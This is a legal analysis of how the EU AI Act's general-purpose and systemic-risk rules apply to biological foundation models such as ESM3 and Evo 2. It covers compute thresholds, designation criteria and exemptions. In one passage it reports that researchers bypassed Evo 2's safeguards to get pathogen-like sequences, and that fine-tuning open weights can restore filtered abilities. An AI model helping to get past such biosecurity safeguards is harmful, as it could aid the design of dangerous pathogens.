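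A wide reading of "language" would give the provider of ESM3 duties for the version behind an interface but none for the version people run on their own computers, which would be awkward for biosecurity. According to Qureshi and colleagues, the online interface for the largest version includes safety filtering. The *ESM3* page of Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, lists both a hosted interface and downloadable code and weights.

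The correction also shows that a model can meet recital 98's measure of size and still fall below the Commission's compute threshold. ESM3 Open has more than a billion parameters, but it would have had to process about 12 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP. The Commission based its threshold on seven small language models and one image generator, and the language models for which it gives token counts processed between 3.3 and 36 trillion. Protein models have less data to learn from, and ESM3 Open would have needed more than fifteen passes through everything its developers had collected.

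The recital also requires "a large amount of data". The Commission could say that 300 billion tokens is not enough, although an amount that is small for English may be large for proteins. Epoch AI thinks data limits progress in biological AI more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for the capabilities relevant to misuse. A compute threshold is therefore a worse guide to what these models can do than to what chatbots can do.

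The Commission may not have wanted to include many models of this kind. It changed the threshold after its public consultation because several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits. It decided that these models were "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope of the AI Act". Epoch AI finds that universities produce most publicly documented biological models. The threshold doesn't exempt developers for being non-commercial, and Evo 2, from a research non-profit, is well above it.

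### Paragraph 20 as a second way in

Hopkins also points out that, however "language" is defined, a model that fails the test can still be general-purpose under paragraph 20 if it displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Paragraph 20 has no compute threshold, so in principle it could apply to ESM3 Open.

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Guidelines offer "no clear regulatory pathway" for ESM3, but they don't discuss this part of paragraph 20. They argue instead from the Commission's example of a music generator that is out of scope even though it can sing lyrics. If a model with narrow language abilities doesn't qualify, they reason, a model with none plainly can't. This doesn't follow, because the Commission excludes the music generator for doing too few things, and it wrote paragraph 20 partly for models that do many things without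 language.

Hopkins is right that this route exists, but paragraph 20 repeats the main conditions of Article 3(63) of the Act without explaining them, so it remains unclear whether breadth within one domain is enough. In the Guidelines, the Commission neither repeats nor withdraws its earlier statement that a model can be general within a single type of data.

Paragraph 20 adds the word "exceptionally", which is not in the Act's definition. The Commission can't add a condition to the Act through guidelines, so the word is best read as a prediction that few models will qualify. In practice, the word still lets a developer whose model fails paragraph 17 assume that the model is outside the rules until the Commission argues otherwise. The Commission would have to base that argument on the particular model's abilities.

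For ESM3, much would depend on how "competently" is interpreted. In Hayes's supplement, the developers compare each version's predicted protein structures with known ones, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match. The largest version scored 0.879, slightly above the 0.861 of ESMFold, a specialised structure predictor. The smallest scored 0.777. ESM3 Open processed four times as much data as the smallest version and may do better. Still, these results suggest that the largest ESM3 could meet the standard on tasks where a smaller one does not.

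The wider evidence on biological foundation models is mixed. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), purpose-built tools still outperform them on specific tasks. The foundation models can still be competent at those tasks, just as a chatbot can play chess competently without beating a chess program. A more serious problem is that they still struggle with cases unlike their training data, and NTI highlights predicting how mutations affect viruses as a particular weakness. It is harder to argue that a model performs a task competently if it is reliable only on familiar proteins.

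The largest ESM3 and Evo 2 are therefore plausibly exceptions, and the case for ESM3 Open is weaker. Paragraph 20 does not support including AlphaFold 2 or RFdiffusion unless the Commission accepts a further argument from Hopkins about how tools work together.

### Models that combine well with others

Hopkins argues that some narrow biological models should count as general because they are easy to combine. For instance, one model can produce a viral genome, and another can predict a property of the virus from that genome. Together, they may do far more than either model alone. She compares this with the Commission's treatment of image generators, which can be general-purpose despite their narrower range because they allow "flexible content generation".

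The comparison doesn't work, because an image generator is flexible on its own, while the narrow biological models in Hopkins's argument get their flexibility from other models. A single image generator can draw a logo, a floor plan or a storyboard from a user's description in words.

The Act also distinguishes a model's generality from whether other software can use it. Usability by other software is the third condition in Article 3(63), and a model must meet it in addition to the conditions about generality and tasks. If being easy to combine were a form of generality, any model that met the third condition would also meet the other two.

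The Commission's speech example is even harder to reconcile with her view. Few models are easier to combine with other systems than one that turns speech into text, since a translator, search engine or chatbot can use its output. Yet the Commission treats such a model as out of scope when transcription is all it does well.

Hopkins still has a good point that someone assessing biological tools one at a time could miss the risks of using them together. But the Act deals with combinations mainly through its rules on AI systems, and those don't treat protein design software as high-risk.

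### Models that produce both text and sequences

The Guidelines have no example of a model that can generate both human language and biological sequences. A scientist might describe a protein to such a model in English and get back a sequence with an explanation of why it was chosen. The model would meet the criterion in paragraph 17 if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, because the criterion requires the ability to generate language but doesn't exclude models that also generate other things.

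The developer could still argue under paragraph 20 that the hybrid is too narrow. That argument should succeed for a model that reads a protein sequence and writes a one-line description of its function, which is close to the Commission's transcription example, but it should fail for a model that answers questions, summarises papers and designs proteins. The Guidelines cover these broader hybrids more clearly than any other biological models.

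There is even less doubt that a chatbot remains a general-purpose AI model when its own provider adds biological training. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

Training compute is harder to count for a hybrid built from existing parts. Suppose a company attaches a small text generator to the largest ESM3 and trains the two together briefly. The company's own training might use far less than 10^23 FLOP, while the parameters it inherited took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. For the systemic-risk tier, the Commission says providers should include the compute used to train inherited parameters. It doesn't say so for the lower threshold, where it counts the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". Counting the inherited compute fits that wording, since earlier updates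 also shaped the parameters, but the company could argue otherwise.

When a chatbot operates a separate biological tool, the chatbot and the tool are two models, even if the user sees only one conversation, and paragraph 17 applies to each. The chatbot's ability to write English doesn't make the biological tool a language generator, and the Guidelines don't require anyone to add the two models' training compute together.

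Developers can therefore stay outside the test by putting a chatbot in front of a protein model instead of building an English interface into the model, which would bring it closer to the definition. Users might be able to design the same proteins in both cases.

### When fine-tuning makes someone a new provider

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Many biological models are made this way, so it matters when fine-tuning a model brings a provider's duties. The European Commission says that someone who modifies another provider's general-purpose AI model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". It treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

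The rule under which modifiers can become providers applies only to modifications of general-purpose AI models. If ESM-2 is not general-purpose, the researchers who made the 58 adaptations of it in Epoch AI's survey do not become providers under this rule. An adapted model could still be general-purpose in its own right, for example if the researchers added broad language abilities, but they would have to assess it by the ordinary test.

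Suppose a company releases a chatbot with 10 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens using about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A biotechnology firm then trains it further on protein data. Under the Commission's indicator, the firm would become a provider once it had used more than 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is enough to train on about 3.3 trillion tokens. One full pass through a dataset as large as ESM3's would take only about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 8% of the original compute, so the firm could train the chatbot extensively on protein data without becoming a provider.

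The answer changes if the firm doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original training took. For a model outside the systemic-risk tier, the Commission then sets the limit at a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, which the same training run exceeds. A firm that works on a chatbot could therefore have duties that it would not have had if the chatbot's developer had disclosed the token count.

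The Commission says few modifications currently reach the limit and that it designed the rule with future ones in mind. A firm that did become a provider would have to document only its changes and the data it used for them, though a firm outside the EU would also have to appoint a representative. A firm that fine-tunes a model on the original provider's behalf doesn't count as a separate modifier. The Commission says control over the model's weights may be important in deciding who made the change.

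The compute limit is a poor measure of biological risk. Epoch AI reports that the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 Open left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data as a safeguard, but that fine-tuning can restore the removed ability when a model's weights are public. Such a change could greatly affect safety while using a tiny share of the original compute. If Evo 2 were a general-purpose AI model, the limit would be about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or training on roughly 3 trillion more tokens. The Commission could still treat a smaller modification as a significant change in capabilities or systemic risk, because the limit is only indicative, but it would first have to accept that Evo 2 is general-purpose.

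## Could a biological model be placed in the systemic-risk tier?

If the Commission or a court accepted that a biological model such as ESM3 or Evo 2 is general-purpose, its developer would have to test it for dangerous capabilities only when the model was also in the systemic-risk tier.

Under Article 51, a model enters the systemic-risk tier if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" show that it has high-impact capabilities (point (a)), or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact (point (b)). Qureshi and colleagues list training compute above 10^25 FLOP as a further condition. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, however, compute above that level only creates a presumption that a model meets point (a), and a provider can contest it.

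### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

No biological model with a published compute figure reaches the threshold. The Act counts cumulative compute, so a model could reach it through further training, but one of Evo 2's size would have to process about 42 trillion DNA base pairs in total, more than four times as many as Evo 2 processed in training.

A developer could reach the systemic-risk threshold sooner by starting from a chatbot. The Commission counts the compute used to train inherited parameters for this tier, so a company that retrained its own 10^25-FLOP chatbot to design proteins would start above the threshold. The presumption would apply as long as the retrained model remained general-purpose.

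Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so this deadline can fall before training ends. When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the tier.

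*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law-firm summary, explains that these arguments must concern the model's capabilities. The developer of a biological model would presumably point to how specialised it is. That could work for a model trained only on plant genomes, but it would be a poor defence for one that is good at modelling viruses, because that specialism is the source of the worry.

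A developer that believes its model isn't general-purpose has no reason to notify the Commission. But it takes a risk by staying silent, because if the Commission learns of an unreported general-purpose model that poses systemic risks, it can designate it as a model with systemic risk.

### Compared with which models?

A model below the threshold can still meet point (a) if an evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". Whether a model that leads only in biology can qualify depends on how one compares capabilities.

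One way is to compare models' overall capabilities. The most advanced general-purpose models are chatbots that can write software, solve mathematical problems and explain scientific papers. Evo 2 can do none of these things, so it would fail this comparison. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page supports this reading. Under that recital, the thresholds and benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors of generality", and a model confined to DNA would score badly on any benchmark that predicts generality well.

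The other way is to compare models one capability at a time. The definition doesn't require a model to match the leading models at everything. If Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations better than any chatbot, it exceeds the leading models in that capability. Annex XIII, which sets the criteria for designation, gives this reading some support because it refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities "for each modality". Separate thresholds would be pointless if only an overall comparison counted.

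Applied literally, a comparison of single capabilities would put far too many models in the systemic-risk tier. A small chatbot that wrote better Estonian poetry than its larger rivals would have a high-impact capability, and its provider would have to notify the Commission and argue for the exception in Article 52. Legislators reserved that exception for unusual cases, so they can't have expected providers to rely on it routinely.

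Comparing models within a modality avoids most of this difficulty. Evo 2 would be compared with other DNA models, while the poetry chatbot would still be compared with the leading chatbots. But the words "for each modality" appear in the annex on designation, not in the definition, so they support a Commission decision under point (b) more than they support the view that Evo 2 falls into the tier automatically under point (a).

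### The missing tests

Even on the generous reading, showing that a biological model has high-impact capabilities would require a test. A 2026 study of 480 biological models by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, casts doubt on whether such tests exist. Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* that the AI Act, the Medical Device Regulation and the proposed Biotech Act all presuppose evaluation frameworks for biological foundation models that nobody has yet developed.

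They worked mainly from Epoch AI's data, supplemented from the scientific literature. They found many benchmarks but no accepted way to judge a model's real-world use from its benchmark score. None of the systems they surveyed had completed what they call an integrated readiness assessment.

The existing benchmarks also have problems. Protein researchers have long-running competitions, such as CASP for predicting structures and CAFA for predicting functions, but tests in genomics are less standardised. The same model can perform quite differently on different benchmarks. Scores can also be misleading, because protein models do unrealistically well on proteins that resemble their training data and much worse on more distant ones. An evaluation under point (a) could use such scores to show that a model leads its field, but a provider that disagreed could probably find another benchmark on which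 it doesn't. Neither score would help much in judging the danger to public health.

Most of the Joint Research Centre's evidence, though, concerns whether a drug company, hospital or regulator could rely on a model. A model that is unfit for clinical use can still be useful to someone with bad intentions. Ruiz Serra and colleagues offer less evidence on misuse, reporting that methods for assessing it are still in development and that "significant uncertainties" remain about safety evaluation.

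Their main example of biosecurity risk is Evo 2. They cite researchers who bypassed its safeguards and got it to produce sequences that closely resemble those of dangerous human pathogens, and they treat this as empirical proof. The result is good evidence that leaving sensitive sequences out of the training data is not a sufficient safeguard, but weaker evidence of a high-impact capability, because a sequence can resemble a pathogen's without working, and one very close to a known sequence may add little to what public databases already contain.

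They also explain why outputs like these are hard to assess. A reviewer can search a chatbot's answer for worrying words, but even a trained expert may not recognise a dangerous DNA sequence without specialised software, which is often the same kind of AI model that produced the sequence.

The study is less reliable on the law. Ruiz Serra and colleagues write that risk assessments by developers of biological tools are currently outside the Act's scope, citing a 2025 publication by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Elsewhere they say some biological models may fall within it. They don't analyse the definition of a general-purpose AI model when making either claim. The study also carries a notice that it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Their finding about missing tests doesn't depend on whether the Act covers these models.

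Developers' own safety policies don't fill the gap either. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have frameworks that cover biological weapons, but wrote them for their general models. Ruiz Serra and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, OpenAI has not evaluated its protein-engineering model, GPT-4b micro, under its framework.

The Commission is paying for better biological tests, though mainly for chatbots. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is part of a consortium that will develop evaluations of frontier models for the Commission over three years. It will adapt existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical virology lab work. That test can't be used on Evo 2, which can't read questions or write answers. SecureBio will also build custom evaluations for threat scenarios that current tests miss, and these could in principle cover biological models.

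In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025) also published a collection of external studies on classification more generally, including a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities and a study of reach as a criterion for systemic risk. For biological models, Ruiz Serra and colleagues recommend that an independent group with expertise in AI, the life sciences and regulation advise the Commission on biosecurity risks and on whether the available assessment tools are suitable.

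Until such tools exist, point (a) is close to unusable for a biological model below the compute threshold, because the Commission could hardly fault a developer for failing to report a capability when there is no agreed way to measure it.

### Designation by the Commission

Designation under point (b) is more promising because it doesn't depend on a single test. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel has 60 members serving two-year terms, and its work includes model classification and systemic risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

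Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. It must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission can then investigate by demanding information and evaluating the model. The panel can't send an alert about a single-task tool such as RFdiffusion, because the article covers only general-purpose models.

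An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to designate a model. Under recital 111, the Commission must make an overall assessment of the criteria in Annex XIII. The table shows how they apply to the largest version of Evo 2.

| Annex XIII criterion | Evo 2 | Does it favour designation? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | 40 billion | Somewhat; large for a biological model |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | About 9 trillion DNA base pairs, from all domains of life | Yes |
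| (c) Training compute | About 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Not strongly; under a quarter of the presumption |
| (d) Modalities, and types of input and output | DNA sequences in and out | Yes; the annex gives biological sequences as an example |
| (e) Benchmarks, tasks without further training, adaptability, autonomy, tools | Several tasks without retraining, but no tools and little autonomy | Mixed |
| (f) Reach in the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users | Anyone can download it, so registrations don't measure its use | Unclear |
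| (g) Number of registered end-users | As above | Unclear |

Criterion (d) is the strongest point in favour, and Qureshi and colleagues rely on it to argue that the Commission could designate ESM3. If we assume Evo 2 is general-purpose, it is hard to see why this criterion should count less for a model that works entirely on biological sequences than for a chatbot that can also handle them.

Criterion (e) is more of an obstacle. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. Evo 2 doesn't plan or carry out tasks by itself. A chatbot could operate it on a user's behalf, but the autonomy would then belong to the chatbot. Evo 2's performance is also uneven. Ruiz Serra and colleagues describe a test of how well it predicts more than eight million sequences from 150 species, in which it did much better on some branches of life than on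 others.

The criteria on users suit online services with accounts. The developer of a model that people download and run themselves may not know how many users it has or where they are. A low number of registered users would therefore be poor evidence that Evo 2 has little reach. The reach of the largest version of ESM3 is easier to assess because people use it through an online interface.

None of the seven criteria measures how much harm a model could do. Based on the developers' documentation, Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. The Commission could use such an analysis to explain why a capability is significant. But it would still have to use the criteria, which mostly measure size, ability and reach, to show that the model is equivalent to those with high-impact capabilities.

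Point (b) lets the Commission designate a model whose capabilities "or an impact" are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so it wouldn't have to claim that Evo 2 is as capable as a leading chatbot. EU courts also tend to give the Commission some latitude in complex technical assessments, provided it explains its reasoning. A reasoned designation of Evo 2 could survive a challenge on the Annex XIII criteria, though a court would still decide for itself whether the model is general-purpose.

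According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

A designation would apply to a particular model, so if the Commission designated the largest ESM3, it would probably need a separate decision for ESM3 Open. Technology's Legal Edge notes that smaller variants produced from a larger general-purpose model also count as general-purpose, but Hayes and colleagues list ESM3 Open as a separately trained model.

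### Is the risk "systemic"?

The Commission can designate a model only as one that presents systemic risks, which Article 3(65) defines narrowly. Springlex's *Article 51*, an unofficial copy of the Act, includes most of the definition. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to, among other things, public health or security. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build on it to the people who use their products.

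The first part raises the comparison problem again. If a model must rival the leading chatbots to have high-impact capabilities, Evo 2 doesn't have them, so its risks can't be specific to them. A provider could also argue that the danger isn't specific to general-purpose models, because narrower tools that clearly aren't general-purpose may pose it too.

There are two good replies. First, the definition refers to the capabilities of general-purpose AI models as a class, so it may describe a kind of risk without requiring each model to have every capability that gives rise to it. This reading also gives some effect to the words "or an impact" in Article 51, which would add almost nothing if the Commission always had to prove high-impact capabilities first. Second, "specific to" can't mean that the risk must come only from general-purpose models, because recital 110 includes biological weapons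 among the relevant risks, and people made those long before AI existed.

Recital 110 is the clearest evidence that legislators regarded help with weapons as a systemic risk. It refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry ...". Qureshi and colleagues think this shows that legislators were considering more than just models that use human language.

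The recital's wording fits chatbots at least as well as biological tools. Halstead associates the worry about lower barriers to entry with chatbots instead. Qureshi and colleagues consider ESM3 Open accessible even to people with little technical skill, but they also expect chatbots to supply much of the biological knowledge a novice would lack. But the recital uses "such as" to introduce lower barriers as an example, so a model that helped an expert design a worse pathogen would also pose a biological risk in the recital's sense.

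The requirement about the value chain can also be read in two ways. A provider could argue that if one person misuses a downloaded model, the harm may spread through a population but not through the value chain. On this view, the definition is about flaws that pass from a model into the many products built on it, such as a bias that turns up in every company's recruitment software.

That argument would also exclude a chatbot that helped one person make a weapon, because it would cause harm in the same way, yet legislators plainly meant the tier to cover that possibility. The requirement is also fairly easy for a biological foundation model to meet. Other researchers adapt these models and build tools on them, so a dangerous capability in the original can reach users who never dealt with its developer. Open weights make this more likely, and recital 110 lists release and distribution strategies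 among the factors that influence systemic risk.

A biological model could pose a systemic risk under the Act if it counts as general-purpose. Limited reach wouldn't rule it out, because the definition also covers foreseeable harm to public health. It would be harder to show that such harm is reasonably foreseeable from a particular model, since there are no agreed tests.

### What the Commission has done so far

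As of early October 2026, there is no public record of a designation or a qualified alert about a biological model. A designation should become public, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish an alert, so the panel could have sent one without outsiders knowing. The panel is active and has held its second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

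The AI Office's first formal steps were not obviously aimed at biology. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some concerned safety, security and external evaluation. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced general-purpose models. The office sent a second group of requests to more than 30 companies about copyright and summaries of training data.

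When explaining these powers, the European Commission refers to the systemic-risk tier as "the most advanced models". This shorthand has no legal effect, but it suggests that officials mainly have the leading chatbots in mind.

The compute threshold is also still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026. The Commission can use a delegated act to amend that figure, add benchmarks and indicators, or specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. A delegated act is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months.

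In principle, the Commission could use these powers to set a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data. It would have to show that the change was necessary to reflect the state of the art, and recital 111's preference for thresholds that predict generality would count against it. It could more easily add biological benchmarks to the annex once good ones exist. Neither change would cover a model that isn't general-purpose, because the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under Articles 51 and 52 doesn't extend to the definitions in Article 3.

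## Which exemptions can the developer of a biological model rely on?

If the Commission or a court decided that ESM3 or Evo 2 is a general-purpose AI model, its developer could still argue that the model exists only for research, or that the developer never placed it on the EU market. Either argument, if successful, would exempt the developer from the Act's whole chapter on general-purpose AI models. If both failed, an open-source licence could remove some of the duties, and an early release date could postpone any that remain until August 2027.

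### Models made only for research

Article 2(6) exempts AI models that their developers made and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The test is the developer's purpose, so ESM3 and Evo 2 do not qualify merely because most of their users are doing research. Recital 25 adds that any other AI system that people may use for research remains subject to the Act. The recital mentions only systems, but the same must hold for models, because otherwise a chatbot would be exempt whenever a chemist used it for research.

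It is unclear whether drug discovery counts as "scientific research and development". The pharmaceutical industry calls inventing and testing medicines "research and development", so a developer could argue that a model made only for that purpose qualifies even if companies pay to use it. Hopkins reads the exemption more narrowly. She thinks it covers only models made for science and not for commercial applications, and that the largest ESM3 model falls outside it. She doesn't cite a ruling, but her reading fits the exemption's purpose. The Act's *Recital 25* begins with support for innovation and respect for the freedom of science, and that freedom is not much at stake when a company sells access to a model.

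The phrase "put into service" is also hard to interpret. For AI systems, Article 3(11) defines it as supplying a system for first use, either directly to whoever will use it or for the developer's own use. Releasing something to the public is normally "placing on the market". Read literally, the exemption in Article 2(6) therefore covers a model that a laboratory builds and uses itself, and perhaps one that it gives to collaborators, but not one that it posts online. But Article 3(11) doesn't mention models, so the phrase can't have its technical meaning when Article 2(6) applies it to them. The European Commission repeats the phrase in its published answers without explaining it.

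A model that its developer publishes for researchers, but that companies can also use, is therefore a borderline case. No developer can control every user, so it is sensible to look at what the developer permits and encourages. A university group that trains a genome model for a study of crop genes, and posts it with the paper under a research-only licence, has a good claim to the exemption, even if a seed company ignores the licence.

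The claim is weaker for ESM3 Open and Evo 2. EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 Open for non-commercial use, which supports the claim, but the Commission could reply that giving away a small model also advertises the company's larger ones. The Arc Institute lets companies build products on Evo 2. It could argue that it only wanted to advance biology and that allowing commercial use doesn't make it a purpose of the model, but that argument would be hard to win because the exemption requires a "sole" purpose.

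If the exemption does apply, none of the Act applies to the model. Article 2(6) has no exception for dangerous models, so a laboratory that built a model of viral evolution purely for science would have no duties under Article 55, however capable the model was.

### Work before release

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on any type of model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Commercial developers can rely on this exemption too, because recital 25 extends it to "product-oriented" research. For example, a company can train a protein model, have the proteins it designs made in a laboratory and abandon the project without any duties under the Act.

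The research exemption fits poorly with the systemic-risk tier. In its Guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says that providers in the tier must assess and mitigate risks from the start of the main training run, and the deadline for notifying the Commission of a model can also fall before training ends. A developer could object that everything before release is exempt research. The Commission could answer that Article 52 expressly requires early notification and that a specific rule prevails over a general one. That answer works for notification but is less conclusive for the other duties. Article 55 helps the Commission because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, but it doesn't specify that they must start before release.

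The Commission treats a model used only in-house as placed on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects people's rights. A firm that designs antibodies for paying clients with its own protein model could meet this test even if the clients never see the model. It is less clear whether a drug company that uses such a model only to find its own drug candidates would meet it. The drug is a product for third parties, but years of laboratory work and trials separate it from the model, so the model's use may not count as "essential".

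### Is a free download a commercial activity?

A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". Under Article 3(10), the supply can be free of charge, so not charging for a model doesn't exempt its developer. A university or non-profit would have to argue that its activity isn't commercial.

The Commission's Guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository for direct download as an example of placing on the market, but add that each case needs its own assessment. Its published answers say only that an open-source release "can" count as placing on the market. For the general meaning of the term, the Commission refers developers to the Blue Guide, its 2022 handbook on EU product rules, which explains commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. Non-profits can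 act in such a context, depending on how regularly they supply goods, what the product is and what they intend, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally fall outside it.

By those measures, a doctoral student who posts one model's weights alongside a thesis is not acting commercially. The Arc Institute is a harder case, and a court could rule either way. It is a non-profit and gives Evo 2 away, but it developed the model with NVIDIA, which sells computing hardware, and it allows commercial use. EvolutionaryScale is a company, so it could hardly deny that its releases, including the free version, were commercial.

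The open-source exemption suggests that free releases can be commercial. It applies only to models that their developers don't monetise, so it would have no purpose if such a release never counted as a placing on the market. But this doesn't show that the Act covers universities. Companies often give models away to attract customers or staff, and the exemption would still be useful to them if every university were outside the Act.

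Legislators could have made the AI Act clearer on when supplying open-source software counts as a commercial activity. Interoperable Europe's *Overview of EU legislation on FOSS* (2024), a Commission page, lists the Act with three other recent laws that deal with free and open-source software. In the recitals to one of them, the Cyber Resilience Act, legislators wrote that supplying open-source software without monetising it should not count as a commercial activity. The AI Act contains no such sentence. In recital 103, the European Union (2024) says only that posting a component on an open repository is not "in itself" monetisation, and this concerns the conditions for the open-source exemption, not whether the developer is on the market.

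Universities produce most of the publicly documented biological models, and many universities could plausibly argue that they do not operate on the market. That argument would be harder to make for a university that regularly releases models, licenses them to companies or uses them to support a spin-off.

### Developers outside the EU

Being based outside the EU does not exempt a developer. Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are established. Without this rule, the Act's chapter on general-purpose models would not cover most of the leading biological models. The Arc Institute and EvolutionaryScale are American, and Ruiz Serra and colleagues found only one European institution, the Technical University of Munich, among the top 20 developers worldwide.

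The developer remains the provider when it uses someone else's repository. If EvolutionaryScale uploads weights to a hosting site, the Commission regards EvolutionaryScale, not the site, as the provider. When several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it can also be the consortium itself. For Evo 2, the coordinator would presumably be the Arc Institute.

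A developer that supplies a model outside the EU can exclude its distribution and use in the EU. If it does so "in a clear and unequivocal way", the Commission will not treat it as the provider when another company brings the model in. That other company becomes the provider if it integrates the model into a system and places the system on the EU market. An American laboratory could therefore pass the provider's duties to a European diagnostics firm with a clear sentence in its licence, provided that the laboratory didn't itself supply the model to EU users.

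With such a sentence, the licence would also not be open source under the Act, because users in the EU would lack the right to use the model. The laboratory might not mind, since it would no longer need the exemption, but European scientists would lose access to the model.

### What the open-source exemption removes

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption removes less than its name suggests:

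| Duty | Ordinary provider | Open-source provider | Any provider in the systemic-risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for providers outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
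| Testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting, security | No | No | Yes |

The first two columns are for providers outside the systemic-risk tier.

Legislators gave two reasons for the exemptions in recital 102: open models help research, innovation and growth, and a model with public weights and documentation is already transparent. The duties on copyright and training data remain because weights don't reveal what data the model was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright. Linux Foundation Europe, in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, welcomes the exemptions but warns developers that they "are not blank cheques".

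The remaining duties are an odd selection for a biological model. Legislators wrote the copyright duty with books, music and pictures in mind. A natural protein sequence is a fact about an organism, not an author's work, although the databases that hold such sequences and the text that describes them may have legal protection. The training-data summary could be more useful for biosecurity, since it might show whether the developer included sequences from human viruses. The Arc Institute could easily write one because it has already published Evo 2's training data.

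The exemption also removes less work than it appears to. To qualify, a provider must publish enough usage information for others to run and adapt the model, and the European Commission says this must include the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations. So although the provider does not have to prepare a file for the AI Office, it must still prepare a shorter one for the public. For a small laboratory outside the EU, the most useful part of the exemption may be not having to appoint a representative.

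Developers of narrow open-source tools don't need the exemption, because the duties don't apply to them. The European Union's *Recital 89* (2024) only encourages them to use common forms of documentation such as model cards, which are short public descriptions of a model and its limits.

Publishing a model's weights serves roughly the same purpose as documentation, because it lets others inspect the model, but it doesn't make the model less able to help with a weapon. The open-source exemption therefore doesn't cover models with systemic risk. If the Commission designated Evo 2 as one, the Arc Institute would have to meet every duty in the last column of the table, including those from which its licence had exempted it.

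### Which licences qualify

An open-weight model, which anyone can download, counts as open source under the Act only if its licence also lets people use, modify and redistribute it freely. The Commission says that a licence fails this test if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or makes users above a certain size obtain another licence. A licence may still require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on similar terms.

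Here is how the licences on some well-known models compare. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 are structure predictors, so they are very unlikely to be general-purpose, but their licences are at opposite ends of the range.

| Model | Terms for the weights at release | Commercial use allowed? | Free redistribution? | Meets the licence condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 Open | EvolutionaryScale's non-commercial licence | No | No | No |
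| ESM3, medium and largest | Weights not published | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Evo 2 | Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind's own terms; scientists must apply for the weights | No | No | No |
| Boltz-2 | MIT, a standard permissive licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Qureshi and colleagues describe ESM3 Open as free for academic and research purposes, and that limit disqualifies it from the open-source exemption. They still call it an open-source model, as many scientists would in everyday speech. They report a mixture of non-commercial and permissive licences across ESM3's code and weights. Permissive terms for the code wouldn't be enough, because the exemption requires the right to use the model itself. If the owner reissued the weights under a permissive licence, ESM3 Open would meet the exemption's licensing condition.

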